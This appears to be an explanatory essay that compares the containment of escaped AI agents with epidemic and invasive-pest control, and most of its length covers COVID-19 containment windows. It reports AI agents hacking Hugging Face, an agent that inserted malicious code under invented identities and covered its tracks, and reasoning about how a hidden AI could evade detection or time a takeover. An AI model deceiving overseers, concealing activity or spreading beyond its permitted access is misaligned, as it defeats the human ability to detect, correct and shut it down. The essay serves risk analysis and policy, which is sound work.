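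METR concluded that agents at these companies could plausibly have started a minimal rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. This judgement applies to agents as of February and March 2026, and METR expected the situation to change considerably within months, according to Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* (2026).

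METR found a containment window, at least for that spring. How useful that window is depends on how fast a deployment could grow. The unmonitored foothold that the researcher found at Anthropic had enough hardware to run about one copy of a leading model. If the copies had somehow found more hardware and doubled every four days, there would have been about 38 after three weeks. If they had doubled daily, there would have been about two million, but they would have run out of hardware, and somebody would have noticed, long before then.

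### What might give a hidden AI away

Barak, a computer scientist who works on safety at OpenAI, expects weaker systems to fail visibly first. He thinks *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* wrongly assumes a sharp threshold between ordinary AI and superintelligence. He expects a long series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last, with failures that grow larger. If people still lose control, he thinks they will have had "many shots and missed them all". In her review of the book, Clara Collier also argues that continuous progress gives people more than one attempt. *Contra Collier on IABIED* disputes her review.

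Continuous progress in AI capabilities can still produce a sudden change in behaviour. One commenter on Barak's post imagines an AI that attempts a takeover only when it estimates its chance of success at 23 per cent. If that estimate rises by one percentage point a day, people watching the AI see nothing unusual for 22 days and then an attempted takeover. Another commenter, who worked with Barak on a study of deceptive models, expects observed misbehaviour to fall towards zero as models get better at recognising tests and companies train away whatever misbehaviour they can see. This decline would look like an improvement in safety.

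Barak is right only if AI systems can do noticeable harm well before they can reliably hide their aims. METR's findings from early 2026 fit that order. Developers must also have time to learn from the failures, and must fix the causes as well as the visible behaviour. A commenter on *The Problem*, an essay setting out MIRI's position, guessed that three years of work with near-human systems would make an AI takeover look about three times less likely. Even then, the systems that researchers catch may not be representative of the ones they miss.

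Hiding also slows growth, because a hidden population can't use much hardware or send many messages. Suppose an unconcealed population doubles every four days and a hidden one every forty. Growing from one copy to about a thousand takes the unconcealed population 40 days and the hidden one 400. If both face a 1 per cent chance of discovery each day, the unconcealed population reaches that size undetected about 67 per cent of the time and the hidden one about 2 per cent. In this simple model, hiding that slows growth tenfold improves the chance of reaching that size undetected only if it cuts the daily risk of discovery by more than a factor of ten.

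Containment works against a population that spreads without people's approval. The AI in Bostrom's story does not need to spread secretly, because its makers trust it and copy it themselves. Gardeners similarly spread Scotch broom by planting it for its yellow flowers.

Secrecy would be harder still if copies did not share one plan. Barak points out that if there were many copies from several companies, some might get caught even if each had judged its chances correctly. If each of a thousand copies independently had a 1 per cent chance of being caught, at least one almost certainly would be. But copies of one model are not independent and may all make the same choice for the same reason. Systems from different companies could also all wait if each were content for another to take power, though Barak thinks a model is unlikely to hold back for the sake of a later one.

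At least some copies would therefore have to differ in their aims or judgement, and investigators would have to recognise that the others might share the flaw behind one copy's slip. The agents in the Hugging Face incident did not all act alike. Many that used the message board never joined the attack, though that does not mean they warned anyone about it.

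## The case that AI systems can be switched off

Unlike a beetle in a forest, an AI model needs a computer, and almost every computer belongs to somebody who pays for its electricity and could cut it off. People who stress this difference think the comparison with outbreaks is too pessimistic, because engineers have far more power over software than doctors have over a virus.

### Machines with owners

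An AI company can cancel an access key or withdraw a model from service. A cloud provider can close an account or stop a rented machine, and whoever runs the building can cut the power. Software firms can also change millions of computers at once. A faulty security update did this by accident in 2024, and a deliberate patch could just as quickly close a security hole that an agent was using. A vaccine, by contrast, takes months to develop and then has to be injected into each person separately. But patches protect only the machines that receive them, and owners are often slow to clean up infected computers.

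A cloud provider can close a paying customer's account as easily as any other once it has a reason, although Aguirre told Gulf News that nobody could turn off an agent that paid its own bills. His worry about agents on other people's machines is more serious, because an owner who hasn't noticed anything wrong has no reason to switch the machine off.

OpenAI could switch off the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but it took about a week to notice the attack. The agents were easy to notice. ThePrint's *OpenAI’s rogue agents are really terrible burglars* (2026) calls them "downright loud" and counts more than 17,000 separate attacker actions and queries. Hugging Face saw the activity and reported it to the FBI, but according to Silicon Prairies' *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), it didn't know who or what was responsible. It could defend its own servers, but only OpenAI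 could stop the agents at their source. According to IBTimes UK, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI detected unusual activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had gone public.

### How much hardware an escaped AI could get

A model's weights have to fit in the memory of the processors that run it. AI companies rarely publish the size of their best models, but suppose one has 10 trillion weights, each stored in half a byte. The weights would take up 5 terabytes. A common type of data-centre server has eight processors and 640 gigabytes of memory, so one copy would need at least eight of those servers working together. At Segerie's price of $1 an hour per processor, they would cost about $1,500 a day. One loaded copy can run many agents at once, which spreads the cost, but the agents still have to find eight suitable servers. Thickstun considers a runaway spread "completely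 unrealistic" for this reason. He told Gulf News that today's smartest models need massive data centres just to run, and that very little of the world's computing infrastructure could host them.

If he is right, scarcity could slow an outbreak and even keep the containment window from closing. The formula for the window assumes that growth never runs out of room. Suppose copies double every four days, responders notice when there are ten, and they can handle up to 1,000. The window closes about 27 days after they notice. But if the outside world has room for only 500 copies, the number never reaches 1,000 and the window stays open. A tropical pest that can survive only in a few heated glasshouses is limited in much the same way.

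An escaped system would also have far less computing power than the people hunting it. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a study for the American research institute RAND, expects it might have to "scrounge" for resources on scattered devices while fighting their defences. A defensive AI could have whole data centres to itself. Vermeer adds that this helps only if an AI's capability depends on how much computing power it has. Defenders also can't search a private computer without the owner's permission or legal authority, however much hardware they have.

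Much of the hardware argument fails if a small open-weight model is enough. A model with 30 billion weights, stored in the same way, takes up 15 gigabytes and fits on one high-end gaming card. Millions of machines could run it, so the ceiling on copies is far above what responders could handle, and the window again closes after 27 days. No AI company can cut the model off either, because the agent isn't renting it from one. Fairly small open-weight models have already copied themselves in tests. Defenders would still have the advantage in a direct contest, with better models and far more machines to run them on. That makes a takeover by small models unlikely, but it doesn't give defenders a way to find every copy.

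Scarce hardware also gives no protection while agents are still on their developer's machines. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell told a conference in November 2026 that OpenAI had "lost control of a big chunk of their own compute infrastructure" to the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Russell called this a significant loss of control, though it may not meet the *International AI Safety Report*'s stricter definition. In his account, the agents took over machines that OpenAI had every right to switch off.

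### Whose failure it was

Some critics in 2026 objected to the idea that AI systems had escaped human control. Misra said that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do", and that they communicated because they had been rewarded for it. The Indian Express article *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* adds that some of their tasks were effectively impossible to complete as intended, so the agents looked for other ways to satisfy the evaluation. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne and a member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, called the hack an example of negligence.

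In Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), Glyn Moody argues that the word "rogue" is an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes good headlines but obscures more important issues. He doesn't dismiss the incidents, though, and describes one at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. An agent there tried to put malicious code into a public software project and invented several human identities to win approval for it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The institute detected the agent when its use of Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, set off a security alert.

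Misra and Guerrero-Saade are probably right that ordinary precautions would have stopped the July attack. But the outbreak comparison doesn't require AI systems to have rebellious intentions, since measles spreads without any intentions. The agents' goals matter more to Bostrom's argument, which depends on a system having hidden aims, and to how long an outbreak would last. An agent that breaks into a machine to pass a test has little reason to keep control of it after the test ends.

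The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer the fullest alternative to the biological picture in *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 AI Snake Oil essay. They object to treating AI as "akin to a separate species" and regard it as a tool that people can and should keep under control, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They expect AI to change society over decades, which leaves institutions time to adapt. One of their examples is the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden stock market plunge in which automated trading probably played a part. Regulators responded with new curbs on trading, including circuit breakers that halt it automatically. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that drastic measures against an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

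*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published by AI as Normal Technology in September 2026, treats the summer's incidents mainly as a security problem and says that known methods of AI control would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. AI control means restricting an agent from outside, whereas alignment means changing the model so that it is less likely to do harm. The paper favors putting extra money into control first and making companies liable for what their agents do. But it rejects the view, common among security specialists, that control is a solved problem, because the methods will have to improve as agents do.

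Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that in 2025 they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. They still claim support for their belief in gradual change, because the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done.

Their admission about basic precautions weakens the case for relying on the off switch, because a company in a hurry may not install or monitor even the good controls that engineers can build. Silicon Prairies is more hopeful. It suggests that people should even welcome such incidents, because institutions learn from accidents, as they did after a student's worm disabled thousands of computers in 1988. Institutions can learn this way as long as the accidents stay small enough to recover from.

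### Switching off at a global scale

Vermeer examines the hardest case, in which an AI has spread around the world, can survive without human maintenance and threatens humanity. He considers only measures with global reach that the United States could take quickly and alone.

The most violent option is to explode nuclear warheads high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. The pulse can reach 50,000 volts per metre, enough to induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre piece of metal. But a windowless building with metal siding cuts the field to a tenth of its strength, and nobody can know without trying it how much damage real equipment would suffer. Each explosion produces a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 of them, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about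 150. Other nuclear powers could mistake this for a first strike and fire back. The pulses could also wreck the power grid, which people would need to fight whatever remained of the AI.

Shutting down the internet would be less destructive, but Vermeer still expects massive economic harm, since factories, banks and emergency services depend on it. He looks at three ways of doing it:

- Networks constantly tell one another which addresses they can reach. If the big backbone companies all withdrew these announcements at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. Most of those companies are probably outside the United States, though, and a capable AI might set up routes of its own.
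- The domain name system, which turns names into numerical addresses, depends on 13 root servers run by 12 organisations, nine of them based in the United States. Vermeer finds this the more tractable target. But many other servers keep copies of the directory, so most lookups would probably go on working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
- Crews could physically disconnect the points where networks meet. There are more than a thousand of these, as well as more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Disabling the 10 or 20 busiest exchanges and the main groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would carry some of the rest.

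All three would at best contain the AI. People would still have to eradicate it from the machines it already occupied, and organise that without the internet.

Vermeer's last option is to fight the AI with other software. One version, which he calls digital vermin, would copy itself across computers and use up their processing power so that the AI had less. He compares this to releasing an invasive pest on purpose. The vermin would need a kill switch if people wanted to remove them afterwards, but the AI might find the switch and use it first. The other version would search for copies of the AI and delete them. It would have to be capable enough to defeat the AI and still obey its makers, and Vermeer doubts it could do both. He still thinks such tools are more likely to work than the other two options, although nobody has built one.

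All this undermines the idea that society can skip precautions because somebody can always switch the AI off later, though it doesn't refute people who doubt that an AI could ever spread so far. Vermeer left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a group of data centres, but he expects them to be the better choice whenever defenders know where the AI is. Defenders know its location most reliably at the beginning, when it is in a few places, so switching it off also has a containment window.

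### How a comparison steers policy

Whether people think of AI as a germ or as a machine with a plug can affect the laws they want. Matthijs Maas's *AI is Like…* (Institute for Law & AI, 2023) lists 55 analogies for AI, including a brain, a weapon and a pollutant. The list doesn't include a pathogen or a pest, though "organism" comes close. It does include "tool", so the view of AI as a normal technology is also an analogy.

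Maas cites a 2011 experiment in which people recommended policies against crime. Most of those who read crime described as a "beast" favoured policing and punishment. Describing it as a "virus" shifted people towards measures like those used in public health, but a smaller majority still favoured policing and punishment.

In AI policy, treating a system as a product suggests regulating it under product safety law, which Maas warns may miss risks that arise during development. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested, and Narayanan and Kapoor now say that their 2025 essay paid too little attention to that stage. Comparisons with computer security can also mislead. Publishing a software flaw has usually helped defenders, because they can patch it, but Maas points out that AI may exploit social weaknesses that are much harder to fix. The agent at the AI Security Institute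 was trying to exploit this kind of weakness by fooling a person.

Maas recommends asking which features a comparison hides and what follows from hiding them, rather than looking for one correct metaphor. The outbreak comparison tends to hide the companies. Health officials tracing a new virus usually have no manufacturer to fine, so a policy copied from epidemic control could cover detection and quarantine but omit liability. An AI agent usually runs on a model that a company trained, and often on a machine that another company rents out. Both companies can take precautions before anything escapes.

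## How the chance to contain SARS-CoV-2 was lost, December 2019 to March 2020

An escaped AI system would be easiest to switch off while it ran in only a few places. The comparable early period for COVID-19 lasted about eight weeks, and for nearly all of it nobody knew there was a new disease. Governments still had time to act after doctors recognised the disease, but the amount of time varied by country, and hardly any government could tell how much it had left.

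### Eight weeks without an alarm

Pekar, Worobey and colleagues (2021), in *Timing the SARS-CoV-2 index case in Hubei province*, estimated when the virus that causes COVID-19 first infected somebody in Hubei, the Chinese province whose capital is Wuhan. Viruses mutate at a fairly steady rate, so the researchers used the differences among 583 genomes collected in China to estimate that their last common ancestor existed around 9 December 2019. But newspapers had reported government records of patients going back to 17 November, so there must have been earlier infections whose descendants died out before anyone took a sample. The researchers simulated outbreaks that each began with one infected person to estimate how much earlier the first infection occurred. Combining the simulations with the genome analysis, they dated it to about 4 November, and probably no earlier than mid-October.

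If the newspaper reports are wrong and the first known case dates from 1 December, the estimate moves to about 17 November. *An Evolutionary Portrait of the Progenitor SARS-CoV-2 and Its Dominant Offshoots* criticises the restriction to genomes from China and puts the date between late October and mid-November.

Pekar and colleagues' median estimate is that four people were infected on 17 November and nine on 1 December. In their simulations, hospital admissions didn't rise until mid-December or later. The few patients had flu-like symptoms and attracted no attention, according to *COVID-19, Urbanization Pattern and Economic Recovery*. On 31 December, Wuhan's health commission announced 27 cases.

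By then about 1,000 people had probably caught the virus, but officials knew of only 27 cases, or roughly one infection in 37. The simulated outbreaks typically doubled every 4.1 days, and at that rate an outbreak takes about three weeks to grow from 27 infections to 1,000. The number of cases officials knew of therefore matched the outbreak's probable size on about 10 December.

This supports the view that people may get no usable warning of an AI takeover, especially since an AI, unlike a virus, could plan to hide. But most of those 1,000 people were probably still in one city. The delay in detection had used up much of the containment window, though containment was still possible.

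### Introductions that failed

In Pekar and colleagues' main simulations, 70.3 per cent of outbreaks died out without any intervention. Typically, these outbreaks involved a single infected person and were over by day eight. None ever had more than 14 people infected at once, or more than 44 in total, so chance alone did not end any outbreak that grew larger.

Whether an outbreak died out depended heavily on location. When the researchers halved the number of simulated contacts between people, to imitate a rural community, 94.5 per cent of outbreaks died out. With a quarter of the original contacts, 99.6 per cent did.

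Their result for superspreading, in which a few people infect many others, is more surprising. Simulated outbreaks died out more often without it, 83.7 per cent of the time, although for a given R, uneven spread usually makes an outbreak from a single case more likely to die out. These simulations held the average number of contacts constant instead of R. A few very sociable people probably raised R, because they were likely both to catch the virus early and to pass it to many others.

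Some of the virus's first introductions abroad also died out. Patients in France and California had the disease in December 2019 and January 2020 without starting lasting outbreaks. In *The emergence of SARS-CoV-2 in Europe and North America*, Michael Worobey and colleagues (2020) used genomes to trace the spread that followed. Early arrivals in Germany and Washington State did not start lasting outbreaks, and the researchers credit quick work by health officials. The first lasting outbreaks in Italy and Washington State came from later arrivals that went undetected.

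For a single escaped AI agent, the high failure rate supports the sceptics. If suitable hardware is as scarce as Thickstun believes, most of the internet would resemble a rural area, with few hosts to which a large model could spread. Frequent escapes would weaken this argument, because at the failure rate in the main simulations, ten independent introductions would all die out only about 3 per cent of the time. Officials also drew the wrong lesson from their successes in January 2020, since a country that had stopped its first few chains of transmission had some reason to think its system was working.

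### Wuhan closes, and the virus is already abroad

In the first three weeks of January, officials knew about the disease while it was still mostly in Wuhan. By 10 January there were 41 confirmed cases. The first death was reported on 11 January, and Chinese authorities published the virus's genome a day later, though local officials held back other information. On 20 January, the authorities began isolating patients early, quarantining their contacts and cancelling mass gatherings across Hubei, according to *Estimation of SARS-CoV-2 mortality during the early stages of an epidemic*. All transport in and out of the city stopped at 10:00 on 23 January, according to Science in the Classroom's *Wuhan lockdown*.

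At the earlier rate of growth, infections would have doubled five or six times in the 23 days between the public notice and the travel ban, turning 1,000 infections into nearly 50,000. About five million people had also left Wuhan before the ban, many of them travelling for the Lunar New Year.

The measures worked quickly inside China. New cases, counted by the day symptoms began, levelled off from 27 January and then fell. China reported 96,972 cases in 2020, according to *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 transmission*. The government was willing to keep hundreds of millions of people at home, and this allowed it to regain control of an outbreak far too large for contact tracers to contain.

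The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January, and other countries spent February looking for travellers from China. By 28 February, the virus had reached at least 51 countries and territories (He 2020, *What further should be done to control COVID-19 outbreaks*). Those outside China had confirmed fewer than 5,000 cases in total, which seems few enough for contact tracers to still handle.

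In early 2020, the outbreak was much larger than official counts showed. *Cryptic transmission of SARS-CoV-2 and the first COVID-19 wave* (Davis et al., 2021) combined a model of the epidemic with data on international travel. It concluded that the virus was probably spreading locally in parts of Europe and the United States by January, and that in early March health systems were detecting only 1 to 4 of every 100 infections. If a country detected one infection in 50 and infections doubled every three days, its official count would have matched the true number of infections about 17 days earlier.

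Reported case counts lagged behind the spread of the virus until March. Italy locked down nationally on 10 March, and the World Health Organization called the outbreak a pandemic the next day. German states began closing schools on 12 March. *Policy disparities in response to the first wave of COVID-19* reports that Germany's daily cases rose from under 100 to 4,000 within two weeks, which means they doubled about every two and a half days. Britain locked down on 23 March.

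*The effect of large-scale anti-contagion policies on the COVID-19 pandemic* covers six countries, including Italy, Iran and the United States. It estimates that early infections grew by about 38 per cent a day where governments did nothing, doubling in just over two days. That is half the doubling time in Pekar and colleagues' simulations of Wuhan. Growth in testing may explain some of the difference, because it makes reported cases rise faster than actual infections. If the faster figure is right, the window for containment was half as long as people relying on the Wuhan data would have thought.

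### Why SARS was stopped in 2003

SARS, caused by a related coronavirus, spread internationally in early 2003 and killed at least 800 people before health authorities contained it. They had no vaccine and didn't catch it especially early. In Singapore, the first patients reached hospital in late February, but strict measures, including home quarantine for people exposed to patients, didn't begin until 22 March.

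*Introducing the Outbreak Threshold in Epidemiology* calculates how many infections it takes before an outbreak has less than a 0.1 per cent probability of dying out by chance. The threshold was about 27 for SARS in Singapore, and the outbreak grew well beyond that. It was about nine for a smallpox outbreak that began in a Birmingham laboratory in 1966, but doctors did not recognise the disease until around the 45th case because Britain had long been free of it. When the virus escaped again in 1978, the first patient infected only one other person before both were isolated. The SARS and 1966 smallpox outbreaks show that responders can still contain an outbreak after it passes the threshold, provided the disease has the right properties.

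Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, worked out which properties matter. They start with R₀, the value of R when nobody is immune and nobody has taken precautions. They then define θ as the share of transmission that happens before a patient has symptoms, or from people who never develop any. Suppose health workers isolate patients as soon as symptoms appear and prevent a fraction ε of the infections those patients would otherwise cause. The reproduction number falls to

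R = R₀ × (1 − ε(1 − θ))

If isolation is perfect, ε is 1 and the formula reduces to R₀ × θ. The outbreak dies out if that product is below 1, or equivalently if θ < 1/R₀. Isolation alone can therefore succeed only if the average patient infects fewer than one person before falling ill.

SARS passed this test easily. Fraser and colleagues put its R₀ at 2 to 4 and θ at under 11 per cent, because patients became most infectious several days after they fell ill. Even at the top of both ranges, a patient would have infected an average of only 0.44 people before symptoms began. Pandemic influenza, with a θ of 30 to 50 per cent, is much harder to control this way.

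Isolating patients once they had symptoms could barely have contained COVID-19. *Time from Symptom Onset to Hospitalisation of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Cases* cites an estimate, from 40 pairs of patients in which one had infected the other, that a third to a half of transmission came before symptoms. With an R₀ of 2.5, each patient would infect between 0.83 and 1.25 people before symptoms. Perfect isolation might just have worked, but no health service isolates perfectly. If isolation prevents 90 per cent of the later infections, the reproduction number of SARS falls from 3 to about 0.6 and the outbreak dies out. For COVID-19, it falls to exactly 1 if a third of transmission comes before symptoms. If half does, it stays at about 1.4 and the outbreak keeps growing.

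The two viruses had similar values of R, so R alone doesn't explain the different outcomes. Officials in January 2020 couldn't have known θ, the share of transmission that comes from people without symptoms. θ is also easy to misread later, because the observed share changes as the response improves. If θ is one third and isolation prevents 90 per cent of transmission from people with symptoms, five-sixths of the remaining transmission comes from people without them.

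For AI, a symptom would be anything that makes an agent noticeable, such as strange network traffic or an unexplained bill. Bostrom's patient, deceptive system has a θ close to 1, so waiting for symptoms would be useless. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were noisy, and in that respect resembled SARS, but OpenAI took about a week to notice what they were doing. Fraser and colleagues count any delay between symptoms and isolation as part of θ, so a noisy agent whose owner isn't paying attention is as hard to contain as a quiet one.

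However, the rule is too strict for some AI agents. Doctors have to identify each patient before isolating them, but cancelling a stolen access key stops every agent that relies on it, including any that nobody has noticed.

### How many contacts tracers had to find

When symptoms appear too late to prevent transmission, health workers have to find the people a patient may have infected before those people fall ill. In *Feasibility of controlling COVID-19 outbreaks by isolation of cases and contacts*, Hellewell, Abbott and colleagues (2020) asked how good such tracing would have to be. They started simulated outbreaks with 5, 20 or 40 cases and ran each combination of assumptions 1,000 times. They counted an outbreak as controlled if there were no new infections between 12 and 16 weeks after the start, and as uncontrolled if it reached 5,000 cases.

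With an R₀ of 1.5, tracers could control outbreaks in most scenarios by finding fewer than half of all contacts. They needed to find more than 70 per cent with an R₀ of 2.5, and more than 90 per cent with an R₀ of 3.5. Control was also harder when an outbreak started with more cases. With 40 initial cases and an R₀ of 2.5 or higher, tracing and isolation looked feasible only if less than 1 per cent of transmission happened before symptoms. For COVID-19, the share was far higher.

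In the model, health workers had unlimited capacity to trace contacts, yet outbreaks that started with 40 cases were still harder to control than those that started with five, because every chain of infection had to end. Investigators would similarly have to find every copy of an escaped AI.

Real contact-tracing teams have limited capacity. In February 2020 the British government's scientific advisers recorded that the public health agency could cope with five new cases a week, and that this might rise to 50. If cases doubled every three days, even that tenfold increase would have delayed the point when tracers were overwhelmed by only about ten days. Britain stopped tracing contacts in the wider community on 12 March.

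The model was pessimistic in one way, because traced contacts in it were isolated only once they had symptoms, whereas a country could quarantine them straight away. *Effective contact tracing for COVID-19*, a systematic review of 32 studies, concludes that health workers have two to three days from the onset of a patient's symptoms to isolate the patient and quarantine at least 80 per cent of the contacts. In one of the modelling studies it covers, tracing and quarantine reduced R from 2.2 to 0.57. Hong Kong, which traced contacts intensively, recorded only 1,084 cases and four deaths in the first four and a half months. However, the review rates the evidence from real outbreaks as very uncertain, since places that traced well usually did other things well too.

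In a study published on 28 February, Hellewell and colleagues concluded that highly effective tracing and isolation would contain the outbreak in most of their scenarios. This was reasonable for an outbreak of 5 to 40 cases, but if Davis and colleagues are right, many countries by then had far larger outbreaks that they hadn't detected. *Efficacy of contact tracing for the containment of the 2019 novel coronavirus* (Keeling, Hollingsworth and Read, 2020) was similarly encouraging about Britain. It predicted that with effective tracing, fewer than one case in six would infect anyone whom tracers missed. Both studies were sensible, but the chance to contain the virus was disappearing, or had already gone, while other scientists were still reading them.

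Contact tracing suits AI incidents fairly well, because computers log their connections, whereas people often forget whom they sat next to. If the logs survive, investigators can work backwards through them long after the event. But a standard of 80 per cent within three days would be hard to meet when the connections cross a dozen companies, and Hugging Face couldn't even tell who was attacking it.

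### Different countries, different windows

New Zealand locked down on 25 March 2020, two days after Britain. It had about 200 confirmed cases, while Britain had more than 6,000. New Zealand had therefore acted about five doublings earlier in its outbreak, and by early June it had no known active cases.

Taiwan never needed a national lockdown that spring. *Investigation of the Efficiency of Mask Wearing, Contact Tracing, and Case Isolation* (Filonets, Solovchuk and colleagues, 2021) attributes its success after the first imported cases to those three measures. South Korea came closer to disaster when a large cluster around a church in Daegu raised its count to about 900 new cases a day at the end of February, more than Italy had at the time. By mid-March, mass testing and tracing had cut this to around 100 a day.

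Italy discovered its outbreak in Lombardy on about 20 February, after the virus had been spreading there for weeks. By the time of the national lockdown, Italy had more than 9,000 confirmed cases. In the United States, the first test kits the federal government sent out in February were faulty, so doctors couldn't test for the virus properly for several crucial weeks. States locked down one by one from 19 March.

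A simple model shows why it was so valuable to act while tracing still worked. Plank, Sushames and colleagues (2025), in *Joint economic and epidemiological modelling of alternative pandemic response strategies*, assume that if everyone cuts their activity to a fraction *a* of normal, transmission falls to *a*², because both the infected person and the person they might infect have to turn up. Holding R at 1 then requires

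a = 1/√(αR₀)

where α is the share of transmission left after testing, tracing and isolation. With an R₀ of 2.5 and no tracing, α is 1 and people have to give up 37 per cent of their usual activity. If tracing removes 40 per cent of transmission (an invented figure), they have to give up only 18 per cent. Countries that had lost the ability to trace had to stay at home about twice as much for the same effect.

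In the same model, an undetected outbreak grows at a rate proportional to R₀ − 1. Under controls that reduce the reproduction number to R, it shrinks at a rate proportional to 1 − R. If R₀ is 2.5 and controls reduce R to 0.5, the outbreak grows three times as fast as it later shrinks, so each day of undetected spread adds three days of restrictions.

An elimination strategy combines strict border controls with quick suppression of any outbreak that gets through. Plank and colleagues calculate that COVID-19 in New Zealand was close to or above the point at which elimination cost less overall than letting the virus spread slowly. Their estimate leaves out the cost of the first outbreak in March 2020. They also warn that elimination may be impossible for countries with long land borders or a lot of uncontrolled traffic.

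That warning applies to the country comparison too, because some of the difference in results came from geography and luck. Taiwan and New Zealand are islands, and South Korea's only land border is closed. Taiwan had a SARS outbreak in 2003, and South Korea had a serious outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, in 2015. New Zealand didn't have its first case until 28 February, when it could already see what was happening in Italy.

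Still, the comparison shows that there were several containment windows, which closed at different times. The chance to stop the virus everywhere probably went in January, when infected travellers left Wuhan faster than anyone could find them. The chance to stop it within a country by contact tracing lasted into February or March, depending on the country. Lockdowns could stop it within a country for longer, but they did much more social and economic harm. China stopped its outbreak this way after tens of thousands of infections.

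Countries that contained the virus needed border controls to keep it out, because it kept arriving from countries that had failed to contain it, and later variants eventually ended most elimination policies. The recoveries in China and South Korea support those who think people can regain control of AI even after a bad start. But a government that removed every rogue agent from its own data centres would still be exposed to copies running abroad, and it would have no equivalent of a vaccine to wait for. Globally, the record supports acting before rogue AI spreads beyond its first few machines.

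### What a week was worth

Contreras, Dönges and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanics of Pandemics* that a response one generation of infections late faces an outbreak about R times as large, and a response *k* generations late faces one about Rᵏ times as large. With an R of 2.5, a delay of three generations makes the outbreak nearly 16 times as large.

Several teams have tried to estimate the effect of earlier action. Lai, Ruktanonchai and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions for containing the COVID-19 outbreak in China*, simulated the epidemic across Chinese cities, using mobile phone location data to estimate travel between them. They estimated that without any measures China would have had 67 times as many cases by the end of February. If the same measures had begun one, two or three weeks earlier, cases would have been 66, 86 or 95 per cent lower, and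 the number of affected cities would have fallen from 308 to 192, 130 or 61. Equal delays would have multiplied cases by 3, 7 or 18.

*Transmission dynamics and control measures of COVID-19 outbreak in China* reaches somewhat lower figures with a different model. *Impact of Non-pharmaceutical Interventions on the Control of COVID-19 in Iran* finds a much smaller benefit there. In November 2025 the UK COVID-19 Inquiry cited modelling in which a lockdown on 16 March 2020, a week before the actual one, reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48 per cent, or about 23,000.

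As a simple check, the last column of the table gives the doubling time at which a week of steady growth would account for the whole estimated benefit.

| Estimate | One week earlier | Three weeks earlier | Doubling time implied by one week |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, Lai and colleagues | 66% fewer cases | 95% fewer cases | 4.5 days |
| China, *Transmission dynamics and control measures of COVID-19 outbreak in China* | 57% fewer cases and deaths | 93% fewer cases and deaths | 5.7 days |
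| England, UK COVID-19 Inquiry | 48% fewer deaths | not given | 7.4 days |
| Iran, *Impact of Non-pharmaceutical Interventions on the Control of COVID-19 in Iran* | 35% fewer infections, 31% fewer deaths | not given | 11 days |

For China, the implied doubling times are close to the 4.1 days that Pekar and colleagues used for Wuhan. Exponential growth at about that rate is enough to produce most of Lai and colleagues' main result, and the phone data and the 308 cities add little. This makes the result more believable as a statement about time.

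England's cases were doubling every three or four days in mid-March, which on its own would suggest a reduction of 70 to 80 per cent. The lower figure is plausible because many people had begun to stay at home after the government advised it on 16 March, so the epidemic was slowing before the law required people to stay at home. The Iranian estimate runs until late September, long after the first measures, and is very uncertain. The same model estimates that Iran would have had between 1.9 million and 77.6 million infections without any measures.

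Critics have good reasons to doubt the exact numbers. Johns Hopkins' *Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China*, a review of Lai and colleagues' study, notes that the model assumes detected patients infect nobody else, which may exaggerate the benefit of detecting cases. The model also combines many separate measures, and it implies that China detected more than half of all infections, which the reviewers think may be far too many. If so, the epidemic was much larger than the model estimates.

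An earlier lockdown may postpone some infections rather than prevent them. As Contreras and colleagues explain, measures that leave R above 1 mostly postpone a wave. So do measures that a government lifts while most people can still catch the disease. The Inquiry's estimate counts deaths only up to 1 July 2020, so it leaves out any that were postponed beyond that date. Postponing infections still saved lives in this pandemic, because doctors learned to treat the disease and vaccines arrived within a year. Delay would save fewer lives against a threat for which no cure was coming.

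Hindsight is a bigger difficulty. On 2 January, three weeks before Wuhan closed, its health commission had just announced 27 cases of pneumonia. Hardly any government would close a city of 11 million people on that evidence, and many residents might have ignored the order. By 16 January, a week before the closure, China had reported a death and scientists abroad had the virus's genome. Wuhan could have closed then, and the Inquiry thinks Britain could also have started a week earlier than it did, calling February 2020 "a lost month" there.

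For AI, these models support early action, but the case is strongest for measures that have few downsides if the alarm is false. On 31 December 2019, the day of Wuhan's first notice, Taiwan knew of no more cases than anyone else, for example, but it began sending health officials aboard planes arriving from the city to check passengers for fever and pneumonia.

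## When eradication of a pest is abandoned

Most people with COVID-19 stop being infectious within a couple of weeks, so a country can eliminate the virus by preventing new infections for long enough. Beetles and weeds, by contrast, keep breeding until somebody kills them, and a few survivors can undo years of work. Governments therefore have to judge at the start whether they can eradicate a pest, and later whether to keep trying. Anyone hunting for copies of an escaped AI model would face the same two decisions.

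### How often eradication works

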